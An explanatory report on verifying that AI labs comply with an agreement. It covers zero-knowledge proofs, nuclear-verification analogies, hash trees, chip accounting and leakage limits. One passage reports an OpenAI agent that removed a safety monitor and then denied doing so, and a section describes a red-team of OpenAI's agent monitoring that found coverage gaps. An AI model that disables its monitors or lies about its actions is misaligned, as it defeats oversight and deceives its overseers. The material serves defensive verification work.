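Enclaves and jointly guarded clusters depend on hardware that someone might tamper with. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, avoids this problem. A lab could run an agreed check on its own computers, and the inspector could confirm the answer with a short calculation on their own computer.

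### Marbles and buckets

Philippe, Glaser and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, give a simple example in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop co-sponsored by the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management. Alice, the host, has two cups of marbles. She wants to show Bob, the inspector, that both cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Suppose each cup holds 37.

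1. Alice privately puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, so that a cup and a bucket together hold 100.
2. Bob chooses at random which cup to pour into which bucket.
3. Bob counts the marbles and finds 100 in each bucket.

Bob would have counted 100 whatever the number in the cups, so he learns nothing about it. Now suppose the cups hold 37 and 30. Alice could prepare buckets of 63 and 70 and hope that Bob pairs them her way. If he pairs them the other way, he counts 107 and 93. Alice has an even chance of going undetected in one round. Over five rounds with fresh buckets, Bob has a 97% chance of catching her, and over 20 rounds her chance of going undetected is about one in a million.

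### Comparing warheads without seeing them

The Princeton researchers' warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. A generator fires them through the warhead at an array of detectors. Some parts of the warhead block more neutrons than others, so the detector counts would normally form an image of its interior. To prevent this, the host preloads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total to an agreed number, *N*. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which to use on the warhead and which on a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. If the two items match, every detector ends up near *N* and the image is blank.

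Random variation could still reveal information about the warhead, because a neutron count varies more when its average is higher. The host therefore adds the same kind of variation to the preloads, so the total in every detector has a mean and variance of *N*, whatever the warhead's design. The result for a matching item then doesn't change the inspector's beliefs about the secret, which is the ideal condition for an information barrier.

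If the warhead is a fake, the host can prepare preloads that work for one pairing of detectors and items but not the other. The inspector has at least a 50% chance of choosing the pairing for which they don't work, in which case an image appears. That image may contain secrets, which gives the host another reason not to cheat, but an honest host who mixed up the detectors could reveal the same secrets by accident. In computer simulations with 367 detectors, an *N* of 1,000 was enough to expose the removal or replacement of large amounts of material. Random variation changes a count of 1,000 by about 3%, so detecting smaller changes requires a higher *N*.

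The detectors contain no electronics that either side could secretly tamper with. One type is a gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. The inspector can examine the detectors afterwards because they hold only the totals.

Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected that the host has to prepare the detectors in secret and make the measurement, so the inspector has little control. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes his alternative, CONFIDANTE, which needs no preloading. Two objects stand on opposite sides of one detector, and a cylinder with a pattern of openings rotates around it. One half of the pattern is the inverse of the other, so when an opening lets neutrons through from part of one object, a solid section blocks those from the same part of the other. The detector records a steady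 rate if the objects are identical, and a rate that rises and falls as the cylinder turns if they differ.

The inspector can watch the data in real time and might even operate the equipment. In a test at Lawrence Livermore, two identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres produced a steady rate, and two different objects did not. Marleau warned that a slight misalignment could reveal an object's outline, though software could prevent this by reducing the data to a single number.

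Both methods show only that two objects match, so the parties still need a reference warhead they trust. An AI inspector usually has no equivalent reference, because the aim is to confirm that a lab's records don't contain something prohibited. Confirming this requires a proof about a computation.

### Proving something about secret code

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives the general form of the statement: the prover ran a particular program on a particular input and got a particular output. In an inspection, the program would be the agreed check, which both sides can read, and the input would be the lab's code, which only the lab can read. The example lab might proceed as follows:

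1. The lab commits to its code by giving the inspector a hash.
2. Software converts the agreed check into a long list of additions and multiplications.
3. The lab runs the check and computes a proof that it has files that match the hash and for which the check answers "no".
4. The inspector verifies the proof. This can take milliseconds, even if the check took hours.

A short proof can cover a long calculation because of a property of polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. The lab encodes all the steps of its calculation in polynomials. If it falsified even one step, the resulting polynomials would differ from the correct ones at almost every point, so a test at one random point would almost certainly reveal the error. With a degree of one billion and 10⁷⁰ points to choose from, a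 false proof would pass less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. The lab also mixes random numbers into the encoding so that the tested values reveal nothing about its code.

Neither side has to trust the other's software, because the lab can write its own program to produce the proof and the inspector can write one to verify it. It therefore doesn't matter who last handled a machine.

### Program sizes and proving times

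*Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis* (Fang, Darais and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to prove the results of static analysis without revealing the program. One of its tests was a taint analysis, which tracks where data from a marked source could go. At the example lab, such an analysis could mark a model's updates and check for any route to another site. It is designed not to miss a real route, so it may report one that the program can never take. A clean result is therefore strong evidence that the code has no such route, but some lawful code would fail.

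*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) addresses the reverse problem, in which the program is public and the input is secret. It proves that well-known programs had security flaws without revealing how to exploit them.

| Statement proved | Program size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a control flow analysis (Fang and colleagues) | 2,000 lines | 29 minutes |
| Result of a taint analysis (Fang and colleagues) | 12,800 lines | 7 minutes |
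| Flaw in GRIT, an image converter (Cuéllar and colleagues) | 3,000 instructions | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool (Cuéllar and colleagues) | 24,000 instructions | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Flaw in OpenSSL, a security library (Cuéllar and colleagues) | 340,000 instructions | 36 hours 45 minutes |

If proving time grew in proportion to code length, a taint analysis of a million lines would take about nine hours to prove, and a control flow analysis about ten days. For larger programs, proving time could well grow faster.

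The two analyses also used different kinds of proof. The control flow analysis produced a 128-byte proof that took 1.4 milliseconds to verify. Proofs of this kind generally need a one-time setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The taint analysis used a method with no secret setup, but its proof was 282 kilobytes long and took 66 seconds to verify. An inspector would probably accept the extra minute to avoid arguing over who ran the setup.

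The OpenSSL proof covered 1.3 million steps of computation, which an ordinary processor could perform in about a millisecond. The proof took roughly 100 million times as long, and the two sides exchanged 460 gigabytes of data.

Some proofs cover everything a system could do rather than one run. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) proved that a secret design meets a public specification. Their largest example was a model of how a device requests a network address, with about two million possible states. Proving that the device would never wait forever took 25 minutes, and verifying the proof took three. A lab might use the same approach to prove that its scheduling software never starts a job without creating a log entry.

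Berrang and colleagues warn that a detailed specification could reveal the secret design even if the proof doesn't. They also note that a missing proof doesn't show that the design breaks the rule, so it should count as "unsure".

### Google's secret circuit

Google has already used such a proof to protect a valuable secret. Its researchers had found a way to break Bitcoin's cryptography on a future quantum computer using fewer resources, and wanted to warn people without helping attackers. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a hash of their circuit (the sequence of operations the computer would perform) and a proof that the circuit is no larger than a stated size and worked on about 9,000 random inputs. The researchers generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so they couldn't choose ones that a faulty circuit would handle correctly.

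Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the security company used flaws in Google's checking program to forge a proof of a seemingly better circuit. Google has since fixed the flaws, which did not affect its scientific claims. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes flaws, all now fixed, that let six other proof systems accept false statements.

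Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust rather than eliminate it. Parties to an AI agreement would still have to review the checking program as carefully as one running in an enclave. The inspector could ask for proofs from two independently developed proof systems, which would guard against a flaw in one system but not against a flaw in the check.

Google's secret lasted about two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), written by one of the Google researchers, describes how André Schrottenloher in France designed similarly efficient circuits after reading the team's earlier papers. Gidney adds that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. An AI lab would run a similar risk if it proved that a training run had reached some result without any known method, because competitors would learn that a new method existed.

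### An audit framework for AI models

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework for auditing AI systems. In their example, a bank proves that a credit score came from its approved model and approved input data, without revealing the model. The bank first converts the model into arithmetic and commits to it. It then sends the auditor a verification key and produces the proof, which the auditor verifies.

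On a desktop computer, the framework took 0.6 seconds to prove one output of a model with 110 parameters. Computing the output took about five millionths of a second, so the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long. Image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds, because the software padded them to the same size. These results are therefore a poor guide to how long a proof would take for a large language model, which has billions of parameters.

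A language model takes three hours on one graphics chip to review the example lab's 110 flagged jobs. If the overhead stayed at 100,000 times, proving that review would take 34 years of chip time, which the lab could divide among many chips. The proof would show only that the model gave those answers, not that they were right.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested proving only a random sample of outputs. Proving one in 1,000 cut the average proving time to about 1.5 milliseconds per output. But as with sampling job records, an inspector who checked only a small share of the results would probably miss a few false ones.

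The framework still requires considerable trust. It assumes that the company hasn't tampered with the programs on its own machine and that the proof software is sound. The proof also concerns the model the company committed to, which may not be the one its customers use. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest attestation from an enclave as one way to address this, but that would require trusted hardware again. Inspectors would face the same problem, because the code a lab had committed to might not be the code its cluster ran.

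### Computing on shared or encrypted data

*Secure multi-party computation* divides a calculation among computers that belong to different parties. The lab splits each secret number into two random-looking shares, keeps one and sends the other to the inspector's computer. Neither share alone reveals the number, but the computers can exchange messages to calculate with the shares and disclose only the final result. The inspector's input can stay secret too. The messages make this slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a two-party run of an image recognition model that took 30 seconds and gigabytes of communication, and a language model with 7 billion parameters that took 22 seconds per token. At that speed, reading the 110 flagged jobs would take about a year and a half. Some of the protocols they cite also assume that everyone follows the rules, and protecting against a host that doesn't would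 add overhead.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The lab could send encrypted job records to the inspector, who would run the query on them and get an encrypted answer. Only the lab could decrypt the answer, so it would have to prove that it had reported the result honestly. Lee describes a related commercial use, in which a customer uploads encrypted source code to a cloud service for static analysis. Calculations on encrypted data are typically thousands of times slower than ordinary ones, or worse, so counting jobs or testing them against a threshold is much more practical than running a language model.

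*A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia prototype that takes measurements from a mock warhead and records them only in encrypted form. Inspectors can analyse the encrypted record later, anywhere, without seeing the host's data. They do not need a trusted computer at the site for the analysis, but they still have to trust the equipment that measures and encrypts, which Negus and colleagues expect them to check with tools they already have. The prototype is a proof of concept, and nobody has used it in an inspection.

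### Which rules suit a proof

Numerical limits suit zero-knowledge proofs best. The example lab could prove that none of its 100,000 job records showed more than 10²⁴ operations. The check requires a few calculations per job, plus recomputing the evening hashes. The kind of system Google used should be able to handle this.

Cryptographic proofs can check only part of the ban on decentralised training. A program can test the rule's technical conditions, but an AI auditor or a human has to judge whether a job's purpose is exempt. The parties could use a proof for the first check and send any jobs it doesn't clear to a computer that both sides secure. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a neutral data centre under joint oversight for the most sensitive checks. If a proof cleared most jobs first, the lab would have to send far fewer records to such a centre.

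Like the evening hashes, a proof covers only the data the lab committed to, so a lab could leave prohibited jobs out of its records and still produce a valid proof.

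## Making sure the program sees the real and complete records

Even a flawless program gives a worthless answer if the host has removed incriminating records first. Suppose the example lab deletes the ten jobs that tested decentralised training and gives the program the other 99,990. The program finds no match and returns "no". That answer is correct for the records it read, and an enclave would still attest to the run.

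Records can mislead the program in three ways, and the lab's evening hashes help with only one of them.

| Failure | At the example lab | Do the hashes expose it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | In April, someone rewrites the code stored with a February job | Yes | A copy held outside the lab |
| False records | A researcher logs a test of decentralised training as a test of a broken network cable | No | Equipment that records the job as it runs, or rerunning the job |
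| Missing records | A team runs jobs that never enter the log | No | Chip time that no record explains, staff interviews, visits |

### Depositing hashes before the question

If the lab makes one hash of a whole day's records, the program needs all of that day's records, about 1,100 of them, to check any one job. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, removes this problem. On a day with only four jobs, it would work like this:

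1. The host adds a random number to each job's record and hashes the two together, which gives *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
2. It hashes these in pairs: *h*₁₂ = hash(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = hash(*h*₃, *h*₄).
3. It hashes the two results to get the root of the tree, hash(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), signs the root and gives it to the inspector that evening.
4. In April, the inspector names the date and asks about job 3.
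5. The host gives the program the record of job 3 with its random number, plus *h*₄ and *h*₁₂.
6. The program computes *h*₃ from the record, then *h*₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the root the inspector has held since that evening.

If anyone has changed a character of job 3's record since the deposit, the roots won't match. The check reveals nothing to the program about the other three jobs. On a real day with 1,100 jobs, the host would have to supply 11 extra hashes, or 352 bytes if each hash is 256 bits.

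A quarterly query reads every job, so it can check every root anyway. The tree is more useful afterwards, when a human inspector wants to read one flagged job, because it lets the host show that the file is the one it committed to without revealing the other jobs from that day.

With an evening deposit, the host has several hours to edit the record of a morning job. The host could shorten this window by committing to each job's code and settings when the job starts, and to its measurements when it ends.

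The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the same order of events, without the hash tree, at some plants that make nuclear fuel. The operator declares its nuclear material in an electronic "mailbox" before it knows whether inspectors are coming, and keeps the declared items in place for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the items with the declarations. They can remeasure the material, whereas a computing job is over by the time anyone asks about it.

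### An escrow for nuclear declarations

The United States has asked North Korea for a complete list of its nuclear sites, but North Korea might fear that the list would be used to choose targets if talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time. The commitment could be a single hash of 256 or 512 bits, which North Korean diplomats could bring to the first meeting on a piece of paper.

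Their hash tree has an entry for every point on a map grid of North Korea, including points with no site. The grid has 151,200 points, about a mile apart, although the researchers expect only 100 to 200 real sites. If American intelligence suspected a particular valley, the United States could give its coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there, without revealing any other location. If it had, inspectors would visit later to check the details, and if it hadn't, a special inspection would follow. The risk of being caught gives North Korea a reason to declare every site from the beginning.

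Philippe and colleagues add several features that an AI lab could copy:

- Each entry has layers, so the host can reveal a site's type first and its inventory later. A lab could reveal a job's time and chip count before its configuration.
- Each entry includes a random number from the inspector, which shows that the host made the commitment after receiving it. The host could still attach today's number to invented records.
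- Each periodic commitment is signed and covers the one before it, so the host can't later replace one period or deny having declared it.
- Each side can choose a hash function it trusts, and the combination is secure as long as either function is.

The empty grid points may be the most useful idea for AI inspections. A lab with 10,000 chips could make one entry per chip per hour, stating which job was running or that the chip was idle. That would be 240,000 entries a day, a tree about the size of North Korea's. An inspector with a tip about one rack of chips on one night could then ask what the lab had declared for those chips that night.

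Special inspections don't carry over as well to AI labs. A weapons site is still there when the inspectors arrive, but an undeclared experiment may have ended months earlier and left nothing to visit.

### The Warhead Passport

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system that updates such declarations up to several times a day. Each warhead has a "Warhead Passport", a chain of commitments that covers its whole life. When a country moves, inspects or dismantles one of its warheads, it adds a commitment to the warhead's new status and a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. For example, the proof could show that the warhead had not gone to a prohibited location, without revealing where it was. The other country can also issue a *data challenge*, which requires the owner to open selected past commitments.

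The project combines American and Russian hash functions, and its software is open source. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but no treaty uses it.

The system takes its data from each country's own inventory database. Perry argues that both governments have good reason to keep these databases accurate, since a state that loses track of a warhead risks theft or unauthorised use. Keeping a false second database is also dangerous because the other side's satellites and intercepted signals might contradict it.

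This argument applies to only some of an AI lab's records. A lab needs correct chip counts and times to share out its cluster, so false entries there would disrupt its own work. It doesn't need a truthful description of what each job was for. If a team agreed to call decentralised training "cable testing", the cluster would run just as well.

### Records that were false from the start

A hash can't expose the false "cable test" entry, and a match might make the inspector more confident in it. The best defence is to take the record from the equipment instead of from the researcher. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, could copy and hash the code it was about to run, so that nobody could run one file and log another. The sealed program would then classify the job by its code, whatever the researcher had called it. The host controls the scheduler, though, so both sides would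 have to review and secure it in much the same way as the sealed program.

Baker and colleagues suggest recording even closer to the source, with network taps that intercept the data passing between chips. Jointly vetted equipment would check that traffic against the work the lab had declared. Developers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest ones need redesigned hardware around the chip. Inferring what a cluster ran from its traffic is also still a research problem.

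Inspectors could also pick jobs at random and rerun part of each one from the committed code and data. If the results differ from the committed measurements by more than rounding could explain, something in the record is false. A small sample would probably miss a handful of false records. Neither side should control the choice of jobs. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations institute for disarmament research, proposes public random number generators for a similar purpose. After a state committed to a declaration about its missile silos, random numbers would select some of them, and satellites would check that those were empty.

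A record can also be false even if nobody at the lab lied, because AI agents now produce many of the records. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) says current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, but it recommends treating everything an agent outputs as untrusted and protecting the recording systems as critical infrastructure. An agent's own summary of its work is therefore weak evidence for an inspection. A log of the commands it sent is better, provided the agent can't write to that log.

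### Accounting for the chips

If a job has no record, the inspector has to look for traces of the resources it used. Baker and colleagues propose estimating a data centre's total computing from physical measurements such as power use, then checking that the declared work adds up to that total.

Suppose the example lab has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. The job records account for 18 million, and the lab says the chips were idle for the remaining 3.6 million. Power readings can test that claim, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

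The result depends on how accurate the readings are. If they are off by 2% of the cluster's capacity, about 432,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed, which is equal to 200 chips running all quarter. At half their full speed, those chips would perform about 7.7 × 10²³ operations. That is 77 times the draft agreement's reporting limit for a training run, but below the 10²⁴ at which a run becomes illegal.

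An experiment on eight chips would use 0.08% of the cluster, far too little for this method to detect. Baker and colleagues developed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so the small experiments covered by a research ban are largely outside their scope. A lab could also hide a larger project by overstating the chip time of its lawful jobs. Reruns might expose this, since a job logged at 500 chip-hours should take about 500 chip-hours when rerun.

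The total covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so a secret data centre would not affect it.

### What two researchers found at OpenAI

OpenAI uses an AI model to review what its internal agents do and flag signs that they are acting against the company's intentions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of how well this monitoring worked. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, ran the test from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. A main aim was to estimate how much of the agents' work the monitor covered.

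At first, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. This is a large gap for an inspector, because such runs are central to AI research.

Constantin also reports the researchers' estimates that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, and 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents, was eligible for monitoring. "Eligible" meant only that the traffic was supposed to reach the monitor. The monitor skipped the step in which an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, which probably left about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unwatched from May to July. OpenAI's staff had found this fault before the researchers' visit and fixed it during the visit.

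OpenAI had earlier given a much more favourable figure. In March, it put the share of coding-agent traffic outside the monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two figures cover different months, so the March figure may have been right at the time.

Suppose an inspector had asked in July whether the monitor's logs contained any restricted research. A sealed program would have read every entry and could have answered correctly about them, but the reinforcement learning runs weren't in those logs. Evening hashes would have matched, because nobody had altered anything. Asking about the monitor's reliability wouldn't have helped either. Bot Mutiny reports that the monitor failed on less than 0.2% of requests, according to information OpenAI showed METR, but that rate doesn't cover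 work that never reached the monitor.

To estimate coverage, the researchers needed a second source for the total amount of work. A query could make a similar comparison by listing every job in the cluster's records in which a model took actions, then removing those that also appeared in the monitor's logs. The reinforcement learning runs would have remained on the list. But this would have worked only if someone had thought to make the comparison and the job records were complete.

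Even with their unusual access, the researchers couldn't measure how much agent work ran on one internal research service, so their estimates leave it out. The 10% figure is very uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it, and later queries can't recover data that nobody recorded.

OpenAI has since expanded the system to monitor every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told METR it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated this.

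The test concerned safety monitoring, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the runs. It had invited the researchers and had its own reasons to want full coverage. A lab trying to conceal research would probably leave larger gaps and make them harder to find.

### Visits by people with wide access

The auditor-in-a-box proposal, which introduced the signed query plan, distinguishes a *positive commitment* from a *negative commitment*. A positive commitment shows that something the host claims is happening, such as the agreed check running on the job records every week. A negative commitment shows that nothing is happening outside the check. Attestation and hashes can support a positive commitment, but a negative one requires someone to look for activity outside the check.

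The proposal addresses this by sending an auditor into the lab with access to its data and part of its code. The auditor works out which questions matter and turns them into automatic checks with very limited output, perhaps one bit a week. The auditor then returns periodically to confirm that the checks are still connected to the lab's real systems and to look for activity the checks miss.

The proposal treats this access as enough for a negative commitment, which seems too strong. The researchers at OpenAI had much more than a questionnaire, yet they couldn't measure one service. A visit can reveal gaps and make large ones less likely, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

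Return visits matter because monitoring coverage can lapse. OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some training runs between March and June, so an inspector visiting in May would have found partial coverage that was gone by 21 July. If inspectors make four unannounced visits a year on random dates, they have about a 51% chance of visiting at least once during a 60-day gap, though they would still have to notice it.

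Repeated visits by outsiders have some precedent. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security, with substantial access to internal systems. METR (2026) reports that the exercise found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI in which evaluators work inside the company. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims for such evaluators to test, the first of which is that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses its models internally.

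Employees can help too, since they may know about a cluster that appears in no record. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the lab.

Wide access exposes the lab's secrets to outsiders, which sealed software was supposed to prevent. OpenAI limited this risk by making the researchers work on company devices that never left the premises, with an escort on site. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also had the right to redact anything it considered confidential from the published account, "in its sole discretion". The leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page redacted version of the 61-page internal report, and the public got a brief summary.

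An inspector from a rival state could not accept that last condition, because the host could redact the discovery of an unmonitored cluster. The parties might instead let the host remove technical details but not the fact that a system exists outside the records. They could also limit what inspectors see. To look for missing records, an inspector mainly needs the list of machines, the network plan, the scheduler's code and the accounts that can start jobs. None of these requires reading the lab's training algorithms, although the cluster's size and layout are also sensitive.

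## What the answers reveal about the lab's research

A sealed program's answers have to reveal something about the host's records to be useful to the inspector. *Leakage* is whatever the inspector learns about the host's secrets beyond whether the host complied. Some of it comes from the answers, and some from side effects such as how long the program takes to run.

### Counting bits

The leakage through answers has an upper limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose an inspector asks *K* questions, and each answer is one of *A* permitted words. There are *A*^*K* possible sequences of answers, so the inspector can't use them to tell apart more than *A*^*K* possible versions of the host's secrets. In bits,

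leakage ≤ *K* × log₂ *A*.

*Agentic Witnessing* applies this limit to its auditor. Each reply is one of four possible answers and so carries at most two bits, which means a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. The limit holds however the inspector words the questions, because the auditor's filter blocks any output other than those four answers.

The example lab's compliance check also has four possible answers. At one query a quarter, it reveals at most eight bits a year, and much of that is the compliance result the inspector is entitled to.

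The total grows with each session, so the parties need a *query budget*, a limit on how many questions an inspector may ask in a period. An inspector who asked for a 256-bit encryption key one bit at a time would have it after 256 questions, within seven sessions of 40 questions. The budget also has to cover everyone who might share answers. If 20 member states each had a session of 40 questions at the same lab and pooled the results, they could learn up to 1,600 bits.

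### Why weights are safe and ideas are not

An inspector could not practically copy a model through compliance answers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits. At 80 bits a session, copying it would take 100 billion sessions.

Research ideas are much easier to extract, because an expert inspector already knows most of the field and only needs to find out which options the lab chose. Suppose the inspector has a list of about a million (2^20) possible training recipes, made by combining published techniques. Each yes-or-no question can rule out half of the remaining recipes, so 20 questions, chosen based on the earlier answers, can narrow the list to one.

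Numerical settings are easier still. The *learning rate* controls how far each training step changes a model's parameters, and a lab may spend months finding a good one. If the inspector knows only that it lies between 0.000001 and 0.01, they would first ask whether it exceeds 0.0001. Each further question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After ten questions, the highest possible value is only 0.9% above the lowest. Three questions might be enough for a competitor, since they narrow the setting to within a factor of about 3.2.

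The host would presumably refuse to sign a question about its learning rate. But it might sign a series of questions that each sound like a compliance check and together could narrow down the size of its largest training run. The program should therefore accept only the thresholds in the agreement. In the draft agreement, these are 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, so the answers would only place the largest run in one of three bands.

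A single bit can be valuable if it confirms that a lab uses a particular method, since a competitor choosing between two approaches could then drop one of them. The number of bits doesn't measure this value well. If the inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that the lab uses some unusual method, asking about it yields only 0.08 bits on average because the answer will almost certainly be "no", but a "yes" would be a major discovery.

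Human review of flagged jobs leaks much more information than the answers do. A 10-kilobyte script contains up to 80,000 bits, a thousand times the limit for a session of 40 questions.

### Rebuilding records from totals

An agreement might also let inspectors ask for totals, but an inspector can subtract one total from another to learn about a single team. If a query for jobs that used more than 5,000 chips in the quarter returns 12, and the same query without one team's account returns 11, that team ran exactly one such job. Suppressing totals below three wouldn't prevent this, because both totals are well above three.

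Overlapping totals can reveal individual records even without such an obvious subtraction. Suppose the inspector asks how many jobs in each pair of A, B and C used a secret method. If the totals are one for A and B, one for B and C, and two for A and C, the inspector can work out that A and C used the method and B didn't.

Small errors in the totals don't prevent this, as Dinur and Nissim showed in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). Their database is a column of *n* zeros and ones. An attacker can ask for the total of any subset, and each answer is wrong by at most *E*. The attacker then looks for any column whose totals match all the answers to within *E*.

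The reconstructed column must be nearly right. Some entries may be 1 in the real column but 0 in the reconstruction. The total over those entries is their number in the real column and zero in the reconstruction. Both totals are within *E* of the same answer, so there can be at most 2*E* such entries. The same limit applies to entries that are 0 in the real column but 1 in the reconstruction, so there are at most 4*E* errors altogether. With 1,000 jobs and answers that are off by no more than ten, the attacker would get at least 960 jobs right.

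Nobody could ask about every subset of 1,000 jobs, but Dinur and Nissim also proved that a manageable number of random subsets is enough if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, which is about 32 for 1,000 jobs. The US Census Bureau later tried a reconstruction from its published 2010 census tables and recovered the exact location, sex, age, race and ethnicity of 46% of the population.

### Adding noise

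*Differential privacy* is a rule for how much random noise to add to an answer. It comes from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ in a single record. A program *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

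The output is then almost equally likely whether or not any particular record is present. With ε = 0.1, for example, adding a record makes any output at most about 11% more likely.

The program can meet this standard for a count by adding a random number drawn from a *Laplace distribution* with a scale of 1/ε, a curve with a sharp peak at zero. If 12,400 of the example lab's jobs ran on a single chip and ε is 0.1, the reported figure has a 95% chance of being off by no more than 30, which an inspector would hardly notice.

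The values of ε add up when inspectors ask several questions about the same records. Ten counts at each of four inspections, with ε = 0.1 for each count, give a total of 4. A set of answers could then be up to 55 times as likely with a given record as without it, which is weak protection. Keeping the total at 1 would require ε = 0.025 for each count, and the errors would grow to as much as 120. Once the inspector has used up the year's allowance, the program has to refuse further questions about those records.

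The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, while a lab's secrets usually span many. If a project used a new method in 500 jobs, a count of those jobs would be about 500, and an error of 30 would not hide the project. The parties could protect whole projects instead of single records. But with ε = 0.1, the program would then have to add noise that often reached 15,000 in either direction, which would make most totals useless in a quarter with only 100,000 jobs.

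### Where noise defeats the purpose

An inspector often wants to know whether the records contain a single prohibited job, but differential privacy guarantees that the output barely depends on any single job.

Under this definition, a program that hides each job well can't reliably detect a single violating job. Suppose the program uses ε = 0.1 and wrongly answers "yes" for an innocent lab in 5% of quarters. It can then answer "yes" in at most 5.5% of quarters for a lab that ran one violating job, and in fewer than 14% for a lab that ran ten. To catch a single violation 95% of the time with the same rate of false accusations, ε would have to be at least 2.9. A "yes" would then be 19 times as likely with the job as without it, which leaves the host little privacy for that job.

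The compliance answer therefore must have no added noise. Noise is more suitable for background figures, such as the share of chip time spent on each kind of work. An inspector could use these to decide what to examine next even if they are inexact.

### Systems that release only totals

AI companies already analyse private logs and release only totals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system at Anthropic. A language model summarises each conversation with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and the system groups similar summaries. The model then describes each group. The system discards groups with too few users, and the model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private details. Staff see what people use the chatbot for without reading the conversations.

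Clio's protection depends on the models following their instructions and on the minimum group size. Clio gives no mathematical guarantee, and users have to trust Anthropic to run it as described.

Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes a version that gives stronger assurances. Google first used it with the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript so that only approved software in a secure enclave can open it. Inside the enclave, an open model sorts the transcript into a category, and a differentially private program counts the categories. Google publishes the code and records the approved versions in a public log, so outsiders can check which analysis the enclave may run.

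The privacy guarantee applies to the counting step, so it holds even if the model makes mistakes or someone asks it about one particular user. The guarantee doesn't show that the model chose the right categories, and it relies on enclave hardware, which a determined operator may be able to break.

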